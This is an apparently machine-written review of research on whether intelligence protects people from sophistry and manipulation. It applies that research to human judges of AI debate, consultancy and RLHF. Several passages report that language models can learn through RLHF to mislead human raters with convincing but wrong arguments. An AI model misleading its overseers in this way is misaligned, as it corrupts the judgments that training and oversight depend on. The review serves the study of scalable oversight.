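# Does Higher Intelligence Protect People from Sophistry and Persuasive Manipulation?

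## What it means to be protected from a misleading argument

Sophistry is argument that persuades without giving good reason for its conclusion. An honest speaker can repeat such an argument in good faith, and a computer system can generate one without intending anything. Psychologists of reasoning have long asked whether more intelligent people are harder to mislead in this way, and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question a practical one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly supply arguments that their users could not have produced. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that reading such an argument does not by itself tell the user whether to accept its claim.

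Suppose someone has to approve or reject an engineering plan, and the AI system defending the plan argues better than they do. Would a more intelligent person be less likely to be misled? The question matters beyond this case because, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, human judgments enter at every stage of training AI systems to behave as people want, from curating the data to auditing the finished system. If intelligence protects people from misleading arguments, choosing intelligent judges is an easy safeguard, and proposals to enhance the intelligence of human overseers have some support. If it doesn't, the same policy could produce wrong verdicts that are harder to overturn, because the people who reached them defend them well.

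One prediction is that people who can keep more premises in mind, notice a missing step and redo a calculation will accept fewer bad arguments. A competing prediction is that, because people often want a particular conclusion to be true, they will use the same skills to find reasons to overlook a flaw in a welcome argument that they would catch in an unwelcome one. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, use the term "motivated reflection" for one version of this, in which people with stronger analytical skills lean more heavily toward news that suits their politics.

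Both possibilities appear in proposals for supervising AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a judge strong enough to follow reasoning they could never have come up with, and another with so much confirmation bias that they accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong. The excuse-making prediction applies only to a judge who cares about the answer. Someone with no opinion on whether a bridge design is sound has no view to defend, so extra ability should either help them or make no difference.

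### Sophistry, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a broad term for changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Much of it is harmless or useful, as when a doctor uses good evidence to talk a patient out of a dangerous diet. Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and sorts most theories of it into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. None of these covers every case, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that there may be no definition that does.

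Sophistry is closest to trickery. The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons "disguised as good" while knowing they are bad. Sophistry, as used here, also means offering bad reasons disguised as good, but it does not require knowing that they are bad. One reason for dropping that requirement is that an AI model can pick up misleading argument in ordinary training without its developers intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) named this "U-Sophistry" in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

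The target of nagging or a guilt trip usually knows exactly what the other person wants. There may be no hidden flaw to find, so skill at finding flaws offers little defense. Any protection that intelligence gives is therefore more likely to work against faulty reasons than against emotional blackmail.

### What "cleverer" could mean

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is what intelligence tests measure. Cognitive reflection is the narrower tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a three-question measure of it, the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct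 answer is five cents.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them undergraduates. A third got no question right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring site, only 48% got all three. The people who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%. People who made the error found the problem easier, and a smooth bad argument may well produce the same feeling of ease.

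Several other traits get lumped in with intelligence:

- Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers, including probabilities and tables of data.
- Need for cognition is a disposition to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. It is a motive, and researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as that abstract thinking appeals to them.
- Education is the schooling a person has had. In the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled from 31 American experiments, more of it brought no credible gain in telling true headlines from false ones.
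- Domain expertise is knowledge of a particular subject. It may be quite different from skill at judging arguments, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which mentions evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts.

These measures overlap to varying degrees. Frederick found a correlation of 0.43 between the CRT and the Wonderlic, a short general ability test that employers use, so the two share a little under a fifth of their variation. Need for cognition correlated at only 0.22 with the CRT and 0.19 with the Wonderlic. Most of the sample were students from selective universities, and their narrow range of ability probably lowered these correlations. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022), which pools many more studies, reports that intelligence and numerical ability together account for 69% of the variation in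 cognitive reflection, with no evidence of a separate reflection factor. In some samples, numeracy overlaps most with CRT scores. *Numerosity Comparison, Estimation and Proportion Estimation Abilities May Predict Numeracy* reports a correlation of 0.71 between the two.

Psychologists disagree about what the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures. In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters separated checking one's intuition from calculating the answer. The two behaved like distinct abilities, but the CRT measured calculation more than reflection. Pennycook and Ross (2016), in a commentary under the same title, disputed the conclusion that the test mainly measures numeric ability. The dispute matters here because much of the evidence on misleading arguments uses the CRT. When high scorers are better at rejecting false claims, the reason could be their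 habit of checking, their general ability or their comfort with numbers, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. Need for cognition is easier to separate from these traits. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* reports that its links with susceptibility to misinformation are limited or inconsistent once researchers account for general ability.

### Where people judge arguments from AI

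Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first toward answers that the second scores highly. Since the raters are often in a hurry, the process rewards what looks correct to them, which Wen and colleagues warn can drift away from what is correct. The problem is worst on tasks that are hard to supervise, where, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), "human approval does not indicate correctness".

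AI debate is a proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person in the original proposal, picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it. If so, a modest difference in judging skill could matter a great deal, though the paper adds that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

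In consultancy, the condition debate is compared with, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding alone. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Consultancy is still the closest arrangement to ordinary life because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a user typically reviews one model's answer with no opponent present.

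### Why resisting persuasion is not the same as judging well

Being protected from misleading arguments means rejecting them while still accepting sound ones. Someone who rejects every argument will never fall for a bad one, but they will also turn down sound plans and ignore true warnings. So a study that finds clever people hard to persuade has not shown that they judge arguments well. To show that, it would have to compare their responses to sound and misleading arguments.

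Signal detection theory, a mathematical framework from the psychology of perception, makes this comparison exact. It assumes that every argument gives the judge an impression of its strength. Sound arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some misleading arguments seem stronger than some sound ones. The judge accepts any argument whose apparent strength is above a certain threshold. Two quantities then describe the judge. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of sound and misleading arguments, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the judge's general tendency to accept or reject arguments, and it depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

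To calculate d′, take the share of sound arguments that the judge accepts and the share of misleading ones, convert each share into a position on the normal bell curve (the function z), and subtract:

d′ = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of misleading arguments accepted)

One common measure of response bias, c, is the negative of the average of the same two z-values. A negative c means that a person tends toward acceptance.

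Suppose Judge A hears 100 sound and 100 misleading arguments, and accepts 80 of the sound ones and 40 of the misleading ones. The z-values of these acceptance rates are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.09. Judge A then reads about a scandal and becomes more suspicious of everything. Judge B hears the same 200 arguments.

| | Accepts, of 100 sound | Accepts, of 100 misleading | d′ | c |
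|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Judge A, more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Judge B | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |

Suspicion halved the number of misleading arguments that A accepted, but it also led A to accept 20 fewer sound ones. A's discernment, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, did not improve. Only B discerns better. Yet an experimenter who showed people only misleading arguments could not tell B from the suspicious A, because each rejects 80 out of 100.

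Overall accuracy can also hide the difference. If nine arguments in ten are misleading, the suspicious A gets 78% right, close to B's 80%. If nine in ten are sound, the suspicious A gets only 62% right, while B still gets 80%. A typical consultancy experiment splits sound and misleading arguments evenly, so its results may not show how accurate a wary judge would be with an adviser that is usually right.

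Sultan and colleagues analyzed 256,337 judgments of news headlines by 11,561 people and found no credible difference between men and women in the ability to tell true from false. Women were slightly more inclined to call a headline false, which made them a little more accurate on false headlines and a little less accurate on true ones. Researchers who tested only false headlines could have mistaken this tendency for a better ability to tell true from false.

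The same distinction applies to people who supervise machines. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using sensitivity and response bias to study how well overseers detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, suggests modeling the judges of AI debates the same way. Zhang and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their mathematical model of a person questioning an AI. Each extra check a claim must pass guards against false claims but gives true claims another chance to fail.

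Their model suggests a source of protection that depends little on how well the judge argues. Someone who correctly checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule against fixed records has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a faulty schedule with 20 requirements, however eloquently the AI defends it. Without such a check, d′ depends on the arguments as well as on the judge. A more skillful sophist makes misleading arguments leave a stronger impression, which makes them harder to distinguish from sound ones, so B's d′ of 1.68 could be lower against a better opponent.

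Signal detection theory also shows that the two predictions about intelligence can both be true. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) treats myside bias, the habit of evaluating claims in favor of one's own prior opinion, as a lower threshold for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones. Higher intelligence could raise a person's sensitivity and also widen the gap between those thresholds. A hypothetical Judge C might accept 92 of 100 sound arguments and 40 of 100 misleading ones for their own side, but only 60 sound and 8 misleading arguments for the other side. C's d′ is about 1.66 on each side, nearly as good as B's. But if an adviser told C only what C already believed, C would accept 40 of its 100 misleading arguments, as many as the less discerning Judge A would.

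## Following a message and giving in to it

The judges in the example above understood every argument they heard. Real listeners often don't, and an argument they can't follow is unlikely to convince them on its merits. Less intelligent people may therefore have some accidental protection against complicated sophistry, while more intelligent people understand just enough of it to be convinced.

### Two stages of persuasion

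The social psychologist William McGuire built a model around this idea in the late 1960s, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count among the milestones of persuasion research. It describes two stages a message must pass through before it changes someone's mind. The first is reception, which means attending to the message and understanding it. The second is yielding, which means accepting what one has understood. According to Chaiken (1980), much persuasion research assumed that speakers, messages and audiences affect opinions only through these stages.

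Intelligence pushes the stages in opposite directions. A more intelligent listener is more likely to take a message in, but also more likely to notice a gap in it or think of an objection. Since influence requires both stages, its probability is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding to a message one has received. A simple formula illustrates how the product behaves:

influence = (1 − e^(−aI)) × e^(−bI)

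The variable I is intelligence, on an arbitrary scale that starts at zero. The first factor is reception, which rises from 0 toward 1 as intelligence increases. A large a means the message is easy to follow. The second factor is yielding, which falls from 1 toward 0 as intelligence increases. A large b means the message's flaws are easy to spot.

Influence is greatest where a little more intelligence adds as much through understanding as it takes away through resistance. Setting the derivative to zero gives a·e^(−aI) = b(1 − e^(−aI)), and solving for I puts the peak at

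I* = (1/a) ln(1 + a/b)

With b = 1, an easy message (a = 2) is most persuasive at an intelligence of about 0.55, and a harder one (a = 0.5) at about 0.81. The people most vulnerable to a message are therefore more intelligent when the message is harder. The harder message still persuades fewer people than the easy one at every level of intelligence, because fewer understand it.

Difficulty alone cannot move the peak past 1/b, the value I* approaches as a shrinks toward zero. With b = 1, even the most obscure message has its peak below 1. Hiding the flaw better has a much larger effect because it lowers b. If the harder message also has a well-hidden flaw (b = 0.25), the peak moves to about 2.20.

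| Intelligence (I) | Easy message (a = 2, b = 1) | Hard message (a = 0.5, b = 1) | Hard message, well-hidden flaw (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

In the last column, a person with an intelligence of 2 falls for the message almost twice as often as a person at 0.5, but may still be much better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones. Suppose sound arguments are just as hard to understand but have no flaw to notice, so b = 0 and everyone who understands them accepts them. The person at 2 then accepts 63% of sound arguments and 38% of misleading ones, for a d′ of about 0.63. The person at 0.5 accepts 22% and 20%, for a d′ of about 0.09.

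These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show where real audiences sit on the curve.

### What experiments on intelligence and persuasion found

In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled studies that measured people's intelligence or self-esteem and how far those people gave in to a persuasive message or to pressure to conform with other people's answers. On average, the more intelligent participants gave in less.

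An average like this can have many exceptions. Suppose the less intelligent of two groups changed their opinions more by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. If opinion change in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread, a random person from the less intelligent group will have changed more than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, against 50% if intelligence made no difference. With a difference of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, it would be about 64%.

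McGuire's model predicts that intelligence should protect people most consistently against pressure to conform. Everyone can understand which answer the rest of the group chose, so intelligence adds almost nothing to reception and matters only through its effect on yielding. In the formula, a becomes very large and influence falls steadily as intelligence rises.

The experiments that Rhodes and Wood pooled are more than thirty years old. Averaging them could also hide differences between messages, since in McGuire's model persuasion can increase with intelligence when a message is hard to understand and decrease when it is easy.

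An average decline also doesn't rule out the hump in McGuire's curve. Finding a peak in the middle requires testing at least three levels of intelligence. In the hard-message column above, people at 0.25 and people at 2 have the same 0.09 chance of being persuaded, so an experimenter who tested only those two groups would conclude that intelligence doesn't matter. McGuire made a similar prediction about self-esteem, and Rhodes and Wood did find that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to influence.

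Rhodes and Wood had no measure of whether the messages were true, so their result shows resistance to persuasion but not an ability to tell true messages from false ones. This is its most serious limitation as evidence about protection against sophistry.

Research on how this resistance works has the same ambiguity. *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) reports two studies and attributes the effect of competence to counterarguing, or thinking of objections to a message, rather than to reception. Someone who is good at this can also think of objections to a sound argument.

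No later meta-analysis of intelligence and persuasion seems to have replaced Rhodes and Wood's. Newer reviews address related questions, such as when people rely on a speaker's credibility.

### Relying on the speaker instead of the argument

In the formula, someone with no ability to follow a message is never influenced by it, but people often accept conclusions they can't follow because a doctor or an engineer vouches for them. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) allows for this by describing two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, people examine the arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to a cue, such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title or the number of arguments, without examining the arguments themselves. "Elaboration" means careful thinking about the information that bears on a message's merits.

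They compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from what she knows. The other hasn't, and may think hard about the pattern of answers instead of the subject, reasoning that "c" has already come up twice, so this one is probably "b".

Taking the central route requires both motivation and ability. Ability here is much broader than intelligence. It also depends on knowledge of the topic, a comprehensible message and freedom from distraction, so a brilliant person may lack it on an unfamiliar subject. As motivation or ability declines, cues matter more and arguments matter less. A person who badly wants the right answer but can't follow the reasoning may have only cues to rely on.

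Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a well-known 1983 experiment in which participants saw a magazine advertisement for an invented product. To vary motivation, the researchers led only some participants to expect that they would soon choose a product of that kind. The advertisement made strong or weak claims and featured either a celebrity or an ordinary person. Participants who expected to choose responded mainly to the quality of the claims, while the others responded mainly to the celebrity.

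Other evidence on cues is more qualified. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 54 data sets to find out when a source's credibility matters most. Low ability or motivation increased the effect of credibility only when people had no prior attitude on the topic and could not form one from the message itself. In that situation the effect also faded quickly. They used prior knowledge and repetition of the message as proxies for ability, and the relevance of the topic as a proxy for motivation, but did not measure intelligence. Their result suggests that people new to a subject are the most easily swayed by an adviser who seems credible.

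Relying on a cue can be reasonable. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that persuasion follows a single route, in which people weigh a speaker's expertise as evidence, much as they weigh an argument. A listener who can't follow the details may do better to accept a reliable expert's conclusion than to try to assess it. But a system that argues fluently can show signs of expertise without being reliable.

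### What careful thinking should do to a bad argument

Petty and Cacioppo expect careful thinking to make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. For specious arguments, which look good but aren't, they distinguish relatively objective thinking from biased thinking. When people think objectively, more scrutiny should improve their discernment by making both the flaws in a specious argument and the strengths of a cogent one more apparent. When they think in a biased way, more effort produces more thoughts in favor of one side.

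Petty and Cacioppo's example of mostly objective thinking is a couple choosing a mortgage for their first home, who want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their own children are delinquents are likely to be biased, because one answer is threatening. Objective thinking only means trying to find the truth, and Petty and Cacioppo don't suggest that it guarantees success.

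The reason a person cares about a topic also affects how easily they are persuaded. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), a meta-analysis, found that people whose enduring values were at stake were harder to persuade. Those with a practical outcome at stake were more open to strong arguments and, less consistently, more resistant to weak ones. An overseer who must live with the consequences of a decision may therefore judge more carefully than one whose ideology is at stake, although both would say they care about the answer.

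Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes formed through the central route will last longer, guide behavior more and better withstand later attempts at persuasion. This is useful when the argument was sound. But someone who follows a specious argument closely, misses the flaw and accepts the conclusion should be harder to correct than someone who merely liked the speaker, because the first person has connected the false conclusion to other things they know and can use those to defend it.

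### The trouble with "strong" and "weak" arguments

Research on argument quality is weaker evidence than it seems on whether careful thinkers see through bad arguments, because of how Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments. They called an argument strong if people who thought about it had mostly favorable thoughts, and weak if the thoughts were mostly unfavorable. Sophistry that people still viewed favorably after thinking about it would therefore count as a strong argument.

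The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the central prediction circular. If careful readers did not find the "strong" arguments more persuasive, researchers would blame their choice of arguments rather than the theory. He compared the finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. The objection applies to the link between strong arguments and careful thought, but researchers still need experiments to find out which people think carefully, or whether they do so when a topic affects them.

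*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) tested how far the popular definition of a strong argument departs from a logical one. Petty and Cacioppo's standard materials are 18 short arguments for making American university students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. In one strong argument, grades rose 31% at a university with the exam and 8% at comparable universities without it. Two judges assessed each argument using a checklist from argumentation theory, which included questions such as whether another explanation is plausible. The strong arguments did better, receiving negative answers to 3% of the questions, compared with 25% for the weak ones. So, at least in this set, the arguments that readers liked were also more logical.

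The strong arguments were also more appealing because they promised effects that students wanted, such as a higher starting salary. The materials mix the desirability of an effect with the probability that the exam would produce it. Areni and Lutz (1988) separated the two in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, and participants noticed the difference in desirability but not the difference in probability. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found similar problems in other experiments, where the "weak" arguments sometimes pointed to irrelevant or even undesirable consequences. Participants can reject a proposal because it would make students more anxious without being skilled at detecting sophistry.

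The 2002 study therefore included an experiment that weakened the logic of the arguments but kept the benefits the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam, 15 for each combination of strong or weak arguments and high or low personal relevance. In the weak version, the university whose grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials during the same period. A teacher, rather than the education ministry, vouched for the improvement in teaching. The evidence that graduates of universities with the exam earned more came from a single hotel and catering school.

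The flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who believed they would have to take the exam themselves. Only two of the 302 positive or negative thoughts that the students listed mentioned any of the flaws. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. The near-absence of comments is stronger evidence that the students missed the flaws, although they had been asked to list their thoughts about the proposal, not to look for mistakes. Being a university student with a personal stake was evidently not enough to make the flaws stand out.

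### Enjoying thought and being good at it

Need for cognition is the disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. Briñol and Petty report in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* that people high in it tend to base their attitudes on the quality of the information in a message, while people low in it rely more on simple cues. They add that a desire for knowledge does not ensure objectivity.

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among people high in need for cognition. The finding became standard evidence for the elaboration likelihood model, but its record since then has been mixed. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online register of replications, covers the large Many Labs 3 project. The project's 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling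 than weak ones, with argument strength explaining about 3% of the variation in their responses. Need for cognition did not reliably change the size of this effect.

Petty and Cacioppo responded that the replication had limitations, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu recovered the effect with a revised procedure. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then ran that procedure on 1,219 people at nine sites. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller. The variation it explained was roughly a fortieth of the variation their statistical model left unexplained. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one. Enjoying thought probably makes people slightly more responsive to what this literature calls strong arguments, but some of that advantage may come from noticing that one set of consequences is more attractive.

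Newer work on corrections also found different results for ability and motivation. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, with 355 and 725 participants, in which people saw misinformation in a news setting and then a correction. Those with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, adjusted their attitudes more after the correction. Need for cognition, the motivation to think hard, was not linked to the size of the adjustment.

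A correction is itself a persuasive message, so the more intelligent people here were easier to influence, whereas in Rhodes and Wood's studies they were, on average, harder to influence. A person who accepts good reasons and rejects bad ones would show both patterns. An experiment would have to include some false corrections to distinguish such a person from someone who simply trusts corrections.

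## Spotting flawed arguments and false claims

To catch flaws like the ones the Nijmegen students missed, a person has to notice that something may be wrong, keep the argument in mind while testing it, judge the reasoning separately from the conclusion, and know enough to check the premises. Intelligence helps more with some of these steps than with others.

### What it takes to catch a bad argument

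People notice a problem only if they check their first impression. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, expect analytical people to be suspicious of an impressive sentence they can't understand, and others to mistake its vagueness for depth. Cognitive reflection should matter most here, because a very intelligent person who never stops to check will miss flaws they could easily have found.

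Testing an argument also takes working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Much of the evidence comes from syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* reviews research in which people with more working memory judge syllogisms better. People also do better when they read the argument than when they hear it, and worse when they have to produce random numbers at the same time. Having the argument in writing may therefore make up for some differences in ability.

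Whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises is separate from whether the conclusion is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. To judge validity, people have to suppose that the premises are true, even if they know otherwise, and ignore how plausible the conclusion sounds. This takes effort, and more intelligent people are generally better at it.

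But reasoning can't supply missing facts. "All metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; therefore sodium sinks in water" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, because sodium floats. A brilliant novelist who knows no chemistry may accept an argument that an average chemistry student would immediately reject. Intelligence helps here mainly by making chemistry easier to learn beforehand.

### When logic and belief disagree

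Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a classic 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, some participants saw these premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

One argument starts from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because an inexpensive cigarette that was addictive would contradict the first premise. The conclusion sounds false, and only 46% of participants accepted the argument as valid.

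Another possible conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, is obviously true but doesn't follow from the premises. Both premises would hold in a world where a few cigarettes were cheap and non-addictive, and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. Every addictive thing in that world would be a cigarette, so the conclusion would be false. Even so, 92% of participants accepted the argument.

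Participants accepted a believable conclusion 92% of the time, whether or not the premises supported it. With unbelievable conclusions, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, was therefore zero for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones, as though they had reasoned only about claims they doubted.

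Later experiments gave different results. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants. On average, people could tell valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether the conclusion was believable (a sensitivity of 0.62) or not (0.67). Believable conclusions mostly made them more willing to call an argument valid, whether or not it was.

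But that average hid a difference between people. Trippas and colleagues used Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores from 182 participants in one of the studies to compare those who got at least one question right with those who got none.

| CRT result | d′, believable conclusions | d′, unbelievable conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| None correct (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

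The more reflective group did better with both kinds of conclusion, but its lead was 0.89 when the conclusion was unbelievable and only 0.36 when it was believable. This is a single study that divided its participants crudely. If the pattern holds generally, reflectiveness protects people least against bad arguments whose conclusions they already believe. This can happen even when people don't care about the conclusion, since few have strong feelings about whether some addictive things are not cigarettes.

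The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured ability more directly, using American students' scores on the SAT, a college admissions test that correlates strongly with general intelligence. Students with higher SAT scores tended to do better on syllogisms in which logic and belief conflicted, with correlations of 0.47 in one sample and 0.41 in another.

Their argument evaluation test is closer to everyday sophistry. Students read short exchanges on public issues, in which a character defends an opinion against a critic, and rate how strong the defense is. The researchers compare these ratings with experts' ratings and separate the effect of the argument's quality from the effect of the student's own opinion. A student who rates every defense as weak gets no credit for doing so. Scores on the test correlated with SAT scores at 0.36 and 0.37. With a correlation of that size,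 the student with the higher SAT score in a random pair will be the better judge of arguments about 62% of the time. The relationship would probably be stronger outside a university sample.

Correlations of this size are typical. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, which are low enough that many intelligent people could still reason badly.

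Participants in the syllogism experiments also typically receive instructions to assume that the premises are true and to consider only whether the conclusion follows. People listening to a sales pitch don't receive such instructions.

### Empty profundity, conspiracy theories and false memories

Some sophistry contains no reasoning to test. Pennycook and colleagues used websites that string fashionable words together at random to generate sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." They asked 280 Canadian undergraduates to rate ten of these from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and the average rating was 2.6. Students who scored higher on a vocabulary test of verbal intelligence tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.37), as did those with higher CRT scores (−0.33). The correlation with numeracy was only −0.13, but the three-question numeracy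 test was unreliable.

Across several studies, Pennycook and colleagues found weaker associations for ratings of mundane statements and of sayings that people conventionally find profound, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain." This suggests that some people who give low ratings can tell the difference and aren't simply hard to impress, although the researchers think a general readiness to find meaning also plays a part.

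Later research supports both explanations. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues combined 46 experiments and found that people with higher cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability were less receptive to pseudo-profound statements. Dolan (2025) reports in an article on the research, *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, that it covered more than 13,600 participants and that cognitive reflection had the strongest link of the three. But people who were impressed by nonsense also tended to see more depth in motivational quotes and mundane statements, so some of them may just rate statements generously.

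The link between reflection and belief in conspiracy theories is weaker but very consistent. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) pooled 145 samples and found a correlation of −0.189, with 94% of the individual estimates negative and no sign of publication bias. The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.219, when studies used a performance test such as the CRT and asked about specific conspiracy theories. Even then, reflection accounts for less than 5% of the variation in belief.

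These questionnaires record how many conspiracy theories a person believes, but some conspiracies are real. Someone who dismissed every conspiracy theory would get the best possible score, even though they would have been wrong about Watergate. The evidence is also mostly correlational. Yelbuz and colleagues knew of only six experiments, too few to establish whether making people think harder would change their beliefs.

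False information can also get into memory without any argument. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged theft, read an account that contains a wrong detail, such as a screwdriver in place of a wrench, and later take a memory test. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) reviewed nine such studies in adults, which reported 23 associations between a cognitive ability and susceptibility to the false information. People with better reasoning, perception or memory were less likely to adopt the wrong detail in almost every category, but no ability protected people completely. Even people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail sometimes adopt the false version.

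Higher ability may help here by giving people a clearer memory to compare with the misinformation. Someone who clearly remembers the wrench has a reason to question the claim that it was a screwdriver. But Brassil and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the advantage comes from storing more detail, noticing the discrepancy or remembering where each piece of information came from.

Listeners can also try to judge the speaker, but intelligence helps only modestly with this. In a meta-analysis, Nora Murphy and Judith Hall found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and accuracy in reading other people. Someone who reads moods well may still fail to recognize a liar, let alone an honest person repeating a bad argument. Readers of a written argument have no face or voice to judge.

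### Telling true headlines from false ones

The meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues is the best evidence that separates discernment from suspicion. Participants saw headlines one at a time and judged whether each was true. They were right about 68% of the time, with nearly the same accuracy on true and false headlines.

Analytical thinking, which the researchers measured with the CRT, had a larger effect on discernment than age, gender, education or political identity. Discernment, measured as d′, averaged 1.19 and was 0.66 higher for people who scored two standard deviations higher on the CRT. High scorers were also slightly more inclined to call any headline false. For a typical headline, the estimates imply that a person one standard deviation above the average CRT score accepts about 74% of true headlines and 19% of false ones, while a person one standard deviation below the average,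 but alike in every other respect the model includes, accepts about 69% and 36%.

This substantial advantage doesn't seem to depend on having plenty of time. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurrying made people worse at telling true news from false, but the link between analytical thinking and this ability stayed much the same. Reflective people may know more, or they may spot useful clues sooner.

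Knowledge probably matters for other groups too. Older adults had better discernment than younger ones (0.38 for two standard deviations of age), despite their reputation for struggling online, and Sultan and colleagues mention accumulated knowledge as one possible reason. Showing where a headline came from raised d′ by 0.44, presumably because people knew which outlets to trust. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, belief in pseudoscience was the most important influence on how well people could tell true health claims from false ones, though the effects were modest.

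#### Are educated people more gullible?

*Educated but easily fooled?*, a press release about the meta-analysis from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people with more education are just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less. The headline alone suggests a stronger claim than the text makes, that education makes people gullible.

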